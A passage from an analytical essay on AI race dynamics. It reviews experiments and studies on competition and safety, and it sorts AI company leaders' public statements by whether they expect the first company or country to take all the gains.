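Only players who won or tied could suffer a "setback", which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

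For players who choose one option and stick to it, Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give these expected earnings in points:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, Unsafe has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, a player does best by matching the rival, although at 90 percent matching an Unsafe rival gains the player very little. These two cases resemble the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where racing and pacing are both stable and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

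Players could also switch between Safe and Unsafe from round to round, which makes safety more fragile than it appears in the table. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90 percent and one player always chooses Safe. A rival who chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback. That rival can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe throughout. The game was therefore close to winner-take-all at every level of risk, because any lead, however small, won the whole prize.

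Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data, which stops researchers from presenting a chance pattern as a prediction. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis.

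The main analysis covers 338 participants and the 2,888 decisions they made from the second round onward. They chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent maximum risk, even though, at that rate, a winner's chance of losing everything was about one in three at 60 percent and about one in two at 90 percent.

At 10 percent maximum risk, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han added this version after seeing their first results. About 69 percent of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent at 60 percent risk and 43 percent at 90 percent risk, so the eight-point difference may come partly from the mix of players. The difference isn't statistically significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

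After these results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players who had just chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. The odds of switching were nearly twice as high, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. In the type of regression they had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds rise by only about a third, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs.

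The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next. This result is barely significant in one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113), although the two differ only in whether they account for the player's first move. In contrast, players who had just chosen Unsafe were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. Unsafe choices also put players ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from that of the player's earlier recklessness.

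Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which strategies that earn more tend to spread. At 10 percent maximum risk, the simulation favours always choosing Unsafe. At 60 percent it favours opening with Unsafe and then copying the rival, and at 90 percent it favours opening with Safe and then copying. However, in the version that best fits the experiment, there is a lot of random switching and payoffs have little influence on which strategies spread, so the simulation adds only modest support to the idea that people race because their rivals do.

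The experiment is better evidence about the belief that rivals will go ahead anyway than about winner-take-all belief. The prize was 100 points in every version and every player knew it, so neither the prize nor beliefs about it varied. A reckless player could ruin only their own earnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm rivals and everyone else. The players were volunteers competing for £2 against anonymous strangers, while the leaders of AI companies know each other, answer to boards and governments, and can propose agreements.

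### When the winner takes more

Other experiments have come closer to testing the effect of the prize. Fernández Domingos and Han review earlier work on contests and tournaments and report that participants often take greater risks when the contest is more winner-take-all, when they have little chance of winning, or when taking risks improves their standing relative to others. The less-safety hypothesis predicts the first finding.

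Awarding a single prize to the highest score can give a contestant who is behind a reason to gamble. Suppose a contestant can play safe and score 50, or gamble on a one-in-four chance of scoring 100 and otherwise score 0. If pay is proportional to the score, playing safe is better because the gamble averages only 25. If only the highest score wins a prize and a rival already has 90, playing safe earns nothing and the gamble wins a quarter of the time. A contestant who already leads with 90 has no such reason to gamble.

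The effect of a winner-take-all belief should therefore depend on whether a company is ahead or behind. A leader who holds the belief has a strong reason to take safety risks if the company is behind, and much less reason if it has a comfortable lead. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the weakest teams take the biggest risks when each team knows only its own capability. Comparing two leaders' beliefs without considering whose company is ahead could hide or exaggerate the effect.

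There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the contest experiments. Fernández Domingos and Han note that the results vary with details such as gender, relative standing and whether participants had won or lost earlier contests. The experiments also rarely involve repeated races in which a risky choice both speeds progress and adds to a growing danger. They show that people take more risks with their own results when only first place wins a prize, but much of the loss from cutting safety work may fall on others.

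### Racing to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which help other scientists understand what proteins do and design drugs that act on them. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, asked whether this competition lowers the quality of the work. The title refers to rivals cutting corners because the others might.

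This field suits the question unusually well because scientists deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records several measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein combined three of these measures into a quality index. The index doesn't depend on the protein's importance or the team's fame, so they could compare careful and careless work across thousands of projects. Their main sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive.

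They expected the most promising proteins to attract the most rivals. To measure a protein's promise, or "potential", they predicted how often other papers would cite its structure, using only facts that scientists could have known before starting. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th:

- The high-potential proteins were about 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race between teams, though such races were uncommon even for them, at roughly one structure in ten.
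- Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, from a typical 1.8 years.
- Their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, a fall that would take an average structure from the middle of the quality ranking to about the bottom quarter.

Because important proteins may be harder to work on, Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which strongly predicts quality. The estimated effect shrank by only about 10 percent. The same lead scientist also produced lower-quality structures on high-potential projects, so the effect isn't just due to careless scientists choosing famous proteins. In that comparison, the quality gap falls to about half a standard deviation, and the difference in speed is no longer statistically significant.

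Hill and Stein's best comparison uses scientists who had less reason to race. Publicly funded structural-genomics groups set out to map as many kinds of protein as possible, and published papers on only about a fifth of their structures. If difficulty alone explained why quality fell as potential rose, quality should have fallen just as much in these groups. It fell by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Hill and Stein subtract this from the decline among other scientists and attribute the remaining 0.4 standard deviations to competition. They consider this a cautious estimate, since the structural-genomics groups may have felt some competition too.

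Structures that two teams had actually raced to finish were only about 0.02 standard deviations worse than the rest, which seems to contradict the main result. Hill and Stein argue that teams work in secret and often don't know which rivals exist, so they respond to the rivals they fear. They therefore compared human proteins with those of other organisms. Human proteins attract more rivals because of their medical uses, but are not more complex. They were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be raced over, and that difference was associated with about two months less work and 0.2 standard deviations lower quality. This supports their explanation, provided that human proteins don't differ from others in another way that affects quality.

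Hill and Stein also changed scientists' beliefs directly. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results, and randomly told them that the chance of another team working on something very similar was either below 10 percent or above 90 percent. Scientists told the chance was high planned to spend 11 months finishing the project, compared with 17 months for those told it was low. They also scored 3.4 percent lower on an index of six checks they might do before submitting the paper, such as repeating key experiments. The drop was between 5 and 10 percent for the most demanding checks.

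In a larger version, 8,237 scientists from several fields responded. Expecting a rival led them to plan shorter work in every field and fewer checks in almost every one.

This is strong evidence that believing in a rival can itself make people hurry, because the scientists were randomly assigned their beliefs. It is weaker evidence about quality, since they only described what they would do in an imagined situation. Fear of a rival cut the planned time by about a third but barely reduced the number of checks, so someone who only counted checks would have missed most of the effect. Counting tests may likewise miss most of the effect at an AI company that keeps every test on its list but allows less time for each.

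Losers of these races still get a substantial share of the rewards. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams who lost a race received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners and were less likely to publish in a top journal. A 2023 draft of the paper estimated that they were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all. Scientists therefore rush for a moderate first-mover advantage, as Choi and colleagues' model of early release would predict.

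Lower quality made the structures less useful for drug design. Structural biologists advise against designing drugs from structures that miss either of two quality thresholds. About 35 percent of the competing scientists' structures missed the first and about 45 percent missed the second. Other teams later redid many of the poor structures and recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repair work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Companies can also fix many faults in AI systems after release, but nobody could do so after the kind of catastrophe that Altman and Amodei have described.

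### Do executives' beliefs predict what their firms spend?

The scientists in these studies made their own decisions about their projects. The leader of a large company has to work through budgets, managers and a board, so their beliefs might have little effect on what the company does.

In *Expectations and Investment*, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2016) tested whether executives' earnings expectations track their investment plans. They used a quarterly survey that asks the chief financial officers of American companies how much they expect earnings and capital spending to change over the next 12 months. Across 56 quarters, average expected earnings growth closely tracked planned investment growth. When expected earnings growth was one percentage point higher, planned investment growth was about 0.6 points higher. A rise of one standard deviation in expected earnings growth went with a rise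 of 0.8 standard deviations in planned investment growth.

The relationship held when they controlled for other possible explanations, such as stock prices, the cost of borrowing, uncertainty about government policy and recent economic growth. The estimate of 0.6 points ranged from about 0.4 to 0.6, depending on which of these they included. Expectations also predicted companies' later spending.

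The finance chiefs' forecasts were often wrong, and Gennaioli and colleagues could partly predict the errors from public information such as past profits. This suggests that the finance chiefs expected recent trends to continue. A belief can therefore be a good guide to what a company will spend even if it is wrong. To predict an AI company's behaviour, we need to know whether its leader believes that the winner will take everything.

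These results don't prove that optimism causes investment. As Gennaioli and colleagues discuss, a company may expect higher earnings because it has already decided to expand. The figures above are also averages across many companies, which smooth out individual differences, so a single leader's forecast probably predicts their company's spending less well.

Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, inferred chief executives' beliefs from how they handled their stock options, which let them buy shares in their company at a fixed price. Chief executives' jobs and most of their wealth depend on the company, so a cautious one would use the options and sell the shares once the profit was large. Under the main measure, chief executives count as overconfident if they at least twice kept five-year-old options when the share price was at least 67 percent above the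 fixed price.

Malmendier and Tate studied 477 large American firms from 1980 to 1994. Each extra dollar of cash flow was associated with about 23 cents more investment under overconfident chief executives than under others. They argue that overconfident executives think highly of their own projects and believe that the stock market undervalues their company. Such executives spend freely when the company has its own cash, but hold back when they would have to sell new shares at a price they consider too low. As this explanation predicts, the effect was strongest in companies that depended on selling shares.

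On average, these executives earned no more by keeping their options than they would have by selling and investing in the stock market as a whole, which suggests they were not acting on good news about their companies that investors lacked. The link between cash and investment was just as strong among those who had lost money by waiting. Still, boards may have chosen confident leaders for companies that were going to invest in this way anyway, and Malmendier and Tate could rule out only some versions of this explanation.

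Their explanation implies that the same belief can raise or lower investment, depending on how much cash a company has. If something similar is true of AI companies, leaders who are confident of winning might spend generously on safety when money is plentiful and cut that spending when it is short. A comparison that ignored the companies' finances could then miss a link between belief and safety investment.

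### What carries over to AI companies

The studies of executives make it reasonable to expect that AI company leaders' beliefs affect what their companies spend, but they cover investment in general, not safety. A leader who expects an enormous prize will probably want to invest more in total, so the safety budget could grow while its share of the total falls. This is another reason to look at safety's share of resources and at how long companies wait before a release, rather than at the size of the safety budget alone.

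Both groups of researchers also had better evidence of belief than a public speech. The finance chiefs answered a survey without having to give their names, so they had little reason to exaggerate. The chief executives who kept their options were risking their own money. But an AI company leader's public talk of an enormous prize can help to raise money. If such statements are only weakly linked to safety investment, beliefs may not matter, or the statements may just be a poor guide to them.

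Hill and Stein identify three conditions under which competition should lower quality in other fields as it did in structural biology. Competitors must agree on which projects are worth the most, losing the race must carry a real penalty, and quality must depend on steady work over time. AI companies appear to meet the first condition, since they all pursue more capable general-purpose models. Whether they meet the second depends on the actual size of the first-mover advantage, but a company would hurry based on its own estimate of that advantage.

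The third condition is less certain for AI safety. Testing a model, fixing its faults and retesting it takes time, so rushing should reduce the quality of that work. Finding a method that reliably keeps a very capable system under control may depend more on a breakthrough, which a few extra months before each release might not bring. If so, the protein studies are a better guide to how racing affects the testing of individual models than to how it affects long-term safety research.

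## What AI company leaders say in public about being first

Public speeches are imperfect evidence of belief, but all five leaders have talked about the future of AI for years, so we can at least compare what they say. Some of their statements describe a market, others a contest between governments, and several a future the speaker wants to prevent.

### Four questions about each statement

We can sort the statements by asking the same questions about each one:

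- How much does the winner get?
- How long does the lead last?
- Is the rival another company, China, or both?
- What does the speaker think follows for safety?

If a speaker doesn't address a question, we record the answer as "not stated", even where we could guess. We count a speaker as holding a winner-take-all belief only if they give strong answers to both of the first two questions.

At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, the host asked Amodei whether American limits on chip exports would push other countries towards Chinese suppliers. Amodei replied that American chips would stay well ahead for about ten years, and that these years were critical for establishing dominance in AI. Whoever did so would have "military and economic dominance everywhere", he said, according to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. His answer describes an enormous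 prize and treats China as the rival. He did not say how long the winner's dominance would last, since the ten years refer to the contest itself. On safety, he said later in the conversation that laws could restrain companies in democratic countries, but he found it hard to imagine two countries slowing down much when the prize was so large.

In August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that "if only one business had superintelligence, that business would outcompete all others." Superintelligence means AI well beyond human ability. Out of context, this looks like one of the strongest winner-take-all statements any leader has made, and it is about companies, not countries.

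But Zuckerberg was describing a thought experiment in which only one company has superintelligence, which he thinks we can avoid by giving it to everyone. To hold a winner-take-all belief, he would also have to think that the first company to build superintelligence could stop others from getting it, and he doesn't claim that. He does think it matters who is ahead, and warns that if the other AI labs lead, power will shift towards large institutions and away from individuals. So his answer to the first question is "everything, if one company has it alone", and he doesn't say how long this would last. He sees other AI companies as the main rivals, and his safety conclusion is to spread access.

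AI company leaders often talk about the danger of one company being the only one with powerful AI, which is different from being the first to build it. Not every warning about concentrated power should therefore be counted as a prediction that one company will win.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was a non-profit research lab. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI might become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project." It planned to work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of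 success within two years.

This is nearly the opposite of winner-take-all reasoning. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, enmity measures how much a team minds losing to a safe rival. OpenAI was in effect promising to have no enmity towards any rival that met its conditions. It also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped somebody else build AGI that benefits everyone.

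The conditions left OpenAI a lot of discretion, though. It didn't name anyone else who would judge whether a rival shared its values or how close that rival was. The promise also didn't cover a rival that OpenAI considered reckless, which is the kind a company would be most tempted to race. In the same document, OpenAI gave a reason to compete, saying it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

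OpenAI was still citing the clause in February 2023, three months after it released ChatGPT. *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the clause as a commitment to help others with safety "instead of racing with them" late in the development of AGI. It also lists a second safeguard, a cap on what OpenAI's investors could earn. OpenAI said that without the cap it might have an incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI was stating the less-safety hypothesis about itself, that a bigger prize would make it less careful. It dropped the cap when it reorganized in 2025.

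By April 2026, OpenAI's main statement of principles omitted the promise to step aside, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the promise intact. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, compared the two documents and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That slightly overstates the change, but a company that meant to keep such an unusual promise would probably have repeated it.

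The closest thing to a replacement is in Altman (2026), *Our principles*. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to make sure that they have solved serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work." This is broader than the Charter in that it could apply even when OpenAI is ahead, but it is also much vaguer. Altman doesn't say what would trigger such a period or promise to stop competing with anyone, and he states an expectation, whereas the Charter made a commitment.

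### Altman and the "ring of power"

Altman's view of the prize for being first is hard to pin down, partly because he has described it in different ways. At the TED conference in April 2025, he predicted that everyone would have great models and that companies would stand out by having the best product. *OpenAI #13*, a critical commentary on the talk, called it "rather bonkers crazy" to think that one company's AGI would be interchangeable with another's. If Altman meant his prediction, he expected an ordinary first-mover advantage, based on customers and good design, and didn't think that the company with the first AGI would win.

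A year later, Altman blamed the industry's conflicts on people who do think so. In an April 2026 blog post, written after somebody reportedly threw an incendiary device at his house, he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". In *The Lord of the Rings*, the ring gives its owner power over others and corrupts almost everyone who holds it. Altman said the ring was "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not AGI itself, according to PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*.

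This testimony is useful because the head of a frontier company is saying that a belief very like the winner-take-all belief has changed how people in the industry behave. He doesn't say whether the belief is false, and he was one of the main participants in the years of disputes he was commenting on. His solution, as Desmarais reported, was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring.

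A leader can sincerely favour broad access to AI and still expect one company to win. OpenAI, for example, could give everyone access to AGI and still be the company that sells it to them. In *Our principles*, Altman contrasts a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold power in a decentralized way. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* pointed out that he leaves out another possibility, a market with many competing providers.

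In June 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, addressed the belief that rivals will go ahead anyway, writing in *Built for broad benefit* that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". They wanted an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary. They also predicted that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years, and said AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

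Arguments for a winner-take-all belief usually start from the prediction of recursive self-improvement. Altman and Pachocki instead concluded from it that safety research will need AI researchers too, and that faster progress makes public coordination more important. So a leader can expect recursive self-improvement without saying that the first company to achieve it will keep its lead.

### Amodei on countries

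Amodei has made the most complete argument that a lead in AI could last, though his argument is about countries. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by securing the supply of chips. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, he wrote an essay defending export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. He argued that both sides would have powerful AI if China could get millions of chips, but that otherwise only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage."

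This has all the parts of a winner-take-all belief, including a large prize, a lasting lead and a mechanism that links them. Amodei presented the lasting lead only as a possibility, and he was equally cautious a year later in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). That essay described the "risk of a runaway advantage", in which the leader pulls further ahead and others may struggle to catch up. He thought then that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors without human help. He concluded that an authoritarian country must not get there first.

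Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, compared a country with powerful AI to an army of Second World War Marines, and a country without it, or three years behind, to an army of medieval swordsmen. Three years is a long time in this industry. A country that believed only this could accept a delay of several months for safety testing, provided that its lead was large enough and its rival didn't speed up. Someone who believed in a runaway advantage would fear the same delay much more, because even a small lead at the wrong moment might be enough to give a rival that advantage.

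Amodei also sees a lead over China as good for safety. In a February 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". He wanted democracies to be ahead partly because he distrusted what authoritarian governments would do with powerful AI, and partly because without a lead "there's this racing dynamic". In the conclusion of his January 2026 essay, he argued that denying China chips would give democracies a buffer of a few years, which they could use to build AI more carefully while still winning.

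Amodei's reasoning resembles the case in Armstrong and colleagues' model where every team knows the others' capability and a leader with a larger lead can be more careful. But that model has one leader, while the democratic side in Amodei's version is several companies that are also racing each other. No single company can use the buffer to be more careful, because the others would overtake it. Amodei recognized this problem. He expected the commercial race to keep intensifying and to make it harder to work on the risk of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes, and he thought only legislation could solve this.

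In the same essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI fundamentally untenable, because if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a long and mostly critical review, concluded that he "essentially affirms his commitment to racing". That seems a fair reading of his position on the race between countries. It is less fair about the race between companies, because he was asking for laws that would bind his own company too.

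### Amodei on companies

Amodei makes much smaller claims about the rewards of being first when the rival is another company. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic wasn't sure how safe the new technology was or whether it wanted to "kick off a race". He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences", since Anthropic could arguably have launched the product that made AI chatbots famous. In this account, OpenAI gained something valuable by moving first, but Anthropic still became one of its main competitors after waiting.

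In Dwarkesh's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said he expected the AI market to develop like cloud computing, where three or four large companies share most of the business because entering it is so expensive. He thought AI models differed from each other even more than cloud services do, so several companies could make a profit without any one taking the whole market.

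Amodei therefore holds something near a winner-take-all belief about countries and appears to reject one about companies. The two views can fit together if the leading companies are all in one group of countries and share its advantage. They are harder to reconcile if AI will build its own successors, because the process that could make a country's lead keep growing should also work for a company that is a few months ahead. Differences in chip supply might explain part of it, since American companies can all buy advanced chips and Chinese companies can't buy as many. But Amodei's argument relies on self-improvement as well as chips, and he doesn't explain why self-improvement would let one country pull far ahead of its rivals but not one company.

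Amodei's examples of companies cutting corners also don't depend on a large prize. Anthropic runs filters that detect and block help with biological weapons, and for some models they make up almost 5 percent of the cost of running the model for customers. Amodei worried about a prisoner's dilemma in which each company removes its filters to save money. A 5 percent saving could tempt a company in any competitive market, whether or not it expects one winner.

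He does think AI could bring in "literally trillions of dollars per year", as he wrote in the January essay, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Axios also reported his view that so much money tempts AI companies' leaders to play down the risks. But expecting four companies to share trillions of dollars is different from expecting one company to get it all, even if both beliefs give a leader a reason to hurry.

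### The cost of arriving late

Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, has usually argued for speed in terms of investment. On Alphabet's July 2024 earnings call, he said the risk of under-investing in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing. He explained that if Google built too many data centers, it could use them for something else.

Zuckerberg made a similar argument on a podcast in September 2025. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate for Meta, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence turned out to be possible in three years and Meta had planned for five, he said, the company would be out of position for what he considered the most important technology in history.

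Zuckerberg can reason this way without believing that the winner takes all, as long as he believes that latecomers lose a lot. Suppose that building early costs Meta an extra $200 billion, which it loses if superintelligence comes late, and that being unprepared for an early arrival would cost it $1 trillion. Building early is then worthwhile if the chance of an early arrival is more than one in six. The $1 trillion could be Meta's share of a market with five successful companies.

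Neither man was talking about safety, but the argument would make a month of extra safety testing look very expensive. If being two years late costs $1 trillion, and the cost builds up evenly, each month of delay costs about $40 billion. Few safety budgets would look large next to that figure.

Amodei also sees a danger in buying too much computing power. In the February 2026 interview, he explained why Anthropic bought less than his forecasts might seem to justify. If it bought enough for the growth he expected and that growth came a year late, the company could go bankrupt. Unlike Google and Meta, Anthropic has no advertising profits to cover such a mistake. How a leader acts on a belief depends on how much cash the company has, as it did for the overconfident executives Malmendier and Tate studied. Amodei expects powerful AI as soon as anyone does, so comparing leaders by spending alone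 would badly understate how strongly he believes it is near.

At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Pichai also predicted a golden age of innovation and said that "the biggest risk could be missing out", according to TIME. He meant that society might miss the benefits of AI, not that Google might lose to a rival, so this remark, unlike the one he made to investors, isn't evidence about first-mover advantage.

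### Zuckerberg's case for spreading access

Zuckerberg has warned about a single winner more consistently than any of the other leaders, and has used the warning to argue against concentrating control over AI. In January 2025, TIME reported, he said he liked the theory that AI is "only God if only one company or government controls it". At the time, he proposed distributing AI equally and pointed to open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

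Six months later he was less sure about open source. Zuckerberg (2025), in *Personal Superintelligence*, wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", which Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took as a sign that the company might scale back its open-source releases. Zuckerberg also expected the rest of the decade to be "the decisive period" for whether superintelligence would empower people or replace large parts of society.

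In a newspaper article on 28 July 2026, he wrote that the defining question was not whether superintelligence will exist "but who will have access to it", according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). He gave his reasons in the longer essay in August. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argued, they would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Similarly, he argued that one person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everybody had those skills, they would find and fix the weaknesses in their own systems.

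The argument works best where attack and defence are about equally easy. It is weaker for biological weapons because, as Amodei argued, a disease spreads by itself while a defence has to reach large numbers of people very quickly. Zuckerberg acknowledged the biological risk in his essay, but noted that people had been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely had. Amodei thinks this is mostly because few people have both the skill and the motive, and that wide access to AI would give dangerous abilities to people who want to kill but lack the skill.

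The implications for safety are unusually clear in Zuckerberg's case. He was willing to contribute engineers and early access to models, but not to slow development. In the August essay he rejected the view that developers could make a single superintelligence safe for everyone by taking enough time, because people disagree about what they want from it. He relied instead on a balance of power. He proposed that frontier companies give the government early versions of their models during training so that it can look for security problems. Meta presented this as a way to improve safety "without slowing the pace of model innovation".

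By 2026, "distribute" also meant more than open source. Zuckerberg promised free versions of Meta's AI for billions of people, and an auction for those who want to buy more computing power. Meta would run these services itself. The company hadn't abandoned open models, and in July it signed an open letter supporting them, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. But AI is less equally distributed if billions of people depend on Meta's servers than if they can run their own copies. The Decoder's point about Altman also applies here.

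### Those who expect no single winner

Among AI company leaders, Microsoft's Satya Nadella has most directly denied that one company will win. On a podcast in February 2025, he predicted that open-source models would limit the power of closed ones, as they had with operating systems, and that business customers would insist on having several suppliers. He also doubted that governments would stand by if one private company became that powerful. In mid-2023, when an interviewer asked him about superintelligence, he said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast", according to TIME. Microsoft sells computing power to many AI companies, so it benefits if there are several of them, but Nadella's reasons are specific enough to check.

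Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reached a similar view while his company was catching up. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business publication *Waves*, he argued that secrecy gives only temporary protection when a technology is changing quickly, and that OpenAI's would not stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team and what they had learned. Six months later, DeepSeek released the model that worried Amodei and let anyone download it. Liang's statement is more credible than most of the others here because he acted on it even though that meant giving up the temporary protection of secrecy.

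When Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, he and his new co-founders announced that the company would have one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would insulate it from short-term commercial pressure. They agreed with critics of racing that competition for customers harms safety. But because the company planned to sell nothing else, it still had a lot to lose if someone else built superintelligence first.

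Musk's statements are mostly about danger and timing. In February 2025 he predicted that AI would be smarter than all humans combined by around 2029 or 2030, as TIME reported. That forecast is about when AI will reach this level, not who will benefit. He was more explicit about rivals in an April 2023 Fox News interview, where he said he had helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. He thought Google had close to a monopoly on AI talent and computing power, and that its co-founder Larry Page didn't take safety seriously enough. So he worried that a careless company would control AI alone, and he responded by creating a competitor. He did so again in July 2023, when he announced xAI, four months after signing an open letter that asked every lab to pause its largest training runs for six months.

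Hassabis has mostly argued for institutions. In February 2025 he said that there was "probably too much" responsibility on the people leading the technology, and he had already proposed international bodies modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, according to TIME. In July 2026 he proposed an industry-funded standards body that would test frontier models before release under federal oversight, and Axios reported that its voluntary reviews might eventually become binding. These proposals suggest that he doesn't trust companies to restrain themselves while they compete. They don't show how much he thinks the winner would get, so ranking him above or below the others on that belief would be a guess.

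### From rival companies to China

Here is how the main statements look when sorted by the four questions:

| Speaker and date | How much the winner gets | How long the lead lasts | Rival | What follows for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Not stated | Not stated | Other AI projects | Stop competing with a safe project close to AGI |
| Pichai, July 2024 | Not stated, but latecomers lose a lot | Not stated | Other companies, by implication | Not stated |
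| Amodei, January 2025 | Military and economic leadership | Possibly lasting | China | Deny China chips |
| Altman, April 2025 | A modest advantage from a better product | Not stated | Other companies | Not stated |
| Zuckerberg, September 2025 | Not stated, but latecomers lose a lot | Not stated | Other companies, by implication | Not stated |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Possible dominance over other countries | Others may struggle to catch up | Mainly China | Laws for companies, chip controls for China |
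| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Companies and countries | An international body that can slow development |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Most military and economic power | Not stated | Mainly China | Mandatory testing and a coalition of democracies |
| Meta (Zuckerberg), August 2026 | Everything, if one company has it alone | Not stated | Mainly other AI companies | Spread access without slowing down |

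None of these leaders predicts that the first company to build very powerful AI will get most of the gains and keep them. Amodei comes closest, but he is talking about countries and describes a lasting lead as a risk. The third column, on how long a lead would last, is nearly empty, although a winner-take-all belief differs from ordinary commercial ambition in expecting the lead to last. The leaders may still hold this belief, because a chief executive who expected to dominate the world economy permanently would have good reasons not to announce it, and some have been franker in private.

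The rivals that leaders named also changed over the same period. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried about other AI projects and didn't mention China. In July 2024, Altman wrote in The Washington Post about a choice between an AI future led by the United States and its allies and one led by authoritarian governments. Amodei proposed his coalition of democracies that October. Both made their arguments about China before DeepSeek's success, so the arguments can't simply be a reaction to it.

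DeepSeek made the argument more urgent. Until then, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, only three to five companies could build frontier models, and all of them were American. He found it worrying that a Chinese company could now match their engineering. After the Paris summit in February 2025, he wrote in Anthropic's *Paris AI Summit* that governments were paying too little attention to the chip supply and that democratic societies must lead in AI. TIME reported that he also described his decisions as balanced on a knife's edge, because humanity might lose control of AI if Anthropic built too fast, and "the authoritarian countries could win" if it built too slowly.

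Naming China rather than other American companies as the rival affects what a leader can propose. An American company can ask Congress to bind its American competitors, but not DeepSeek. Amodei did this in June 2026 when he called for mandatory testing modelled on government aircraft certification. A leader who names China as the rival can therefore favour strict rules at home and still reject any slowdown that would let China catch up, while one who names other American companies has less reason to object to a common rule.

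In 2026, Altman's public statements shifted partly back towards the race between companies. After the June proposal for an international body, he told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape a July petition in which more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs asked the US government to create international tools for deliberately slowing AI down. According to Axios, he wanted the government, rather than any one company, to decide when to use them. Zuckerberg also wanted America and its allies to lead, but he directed most of his criticism at the other American labs.

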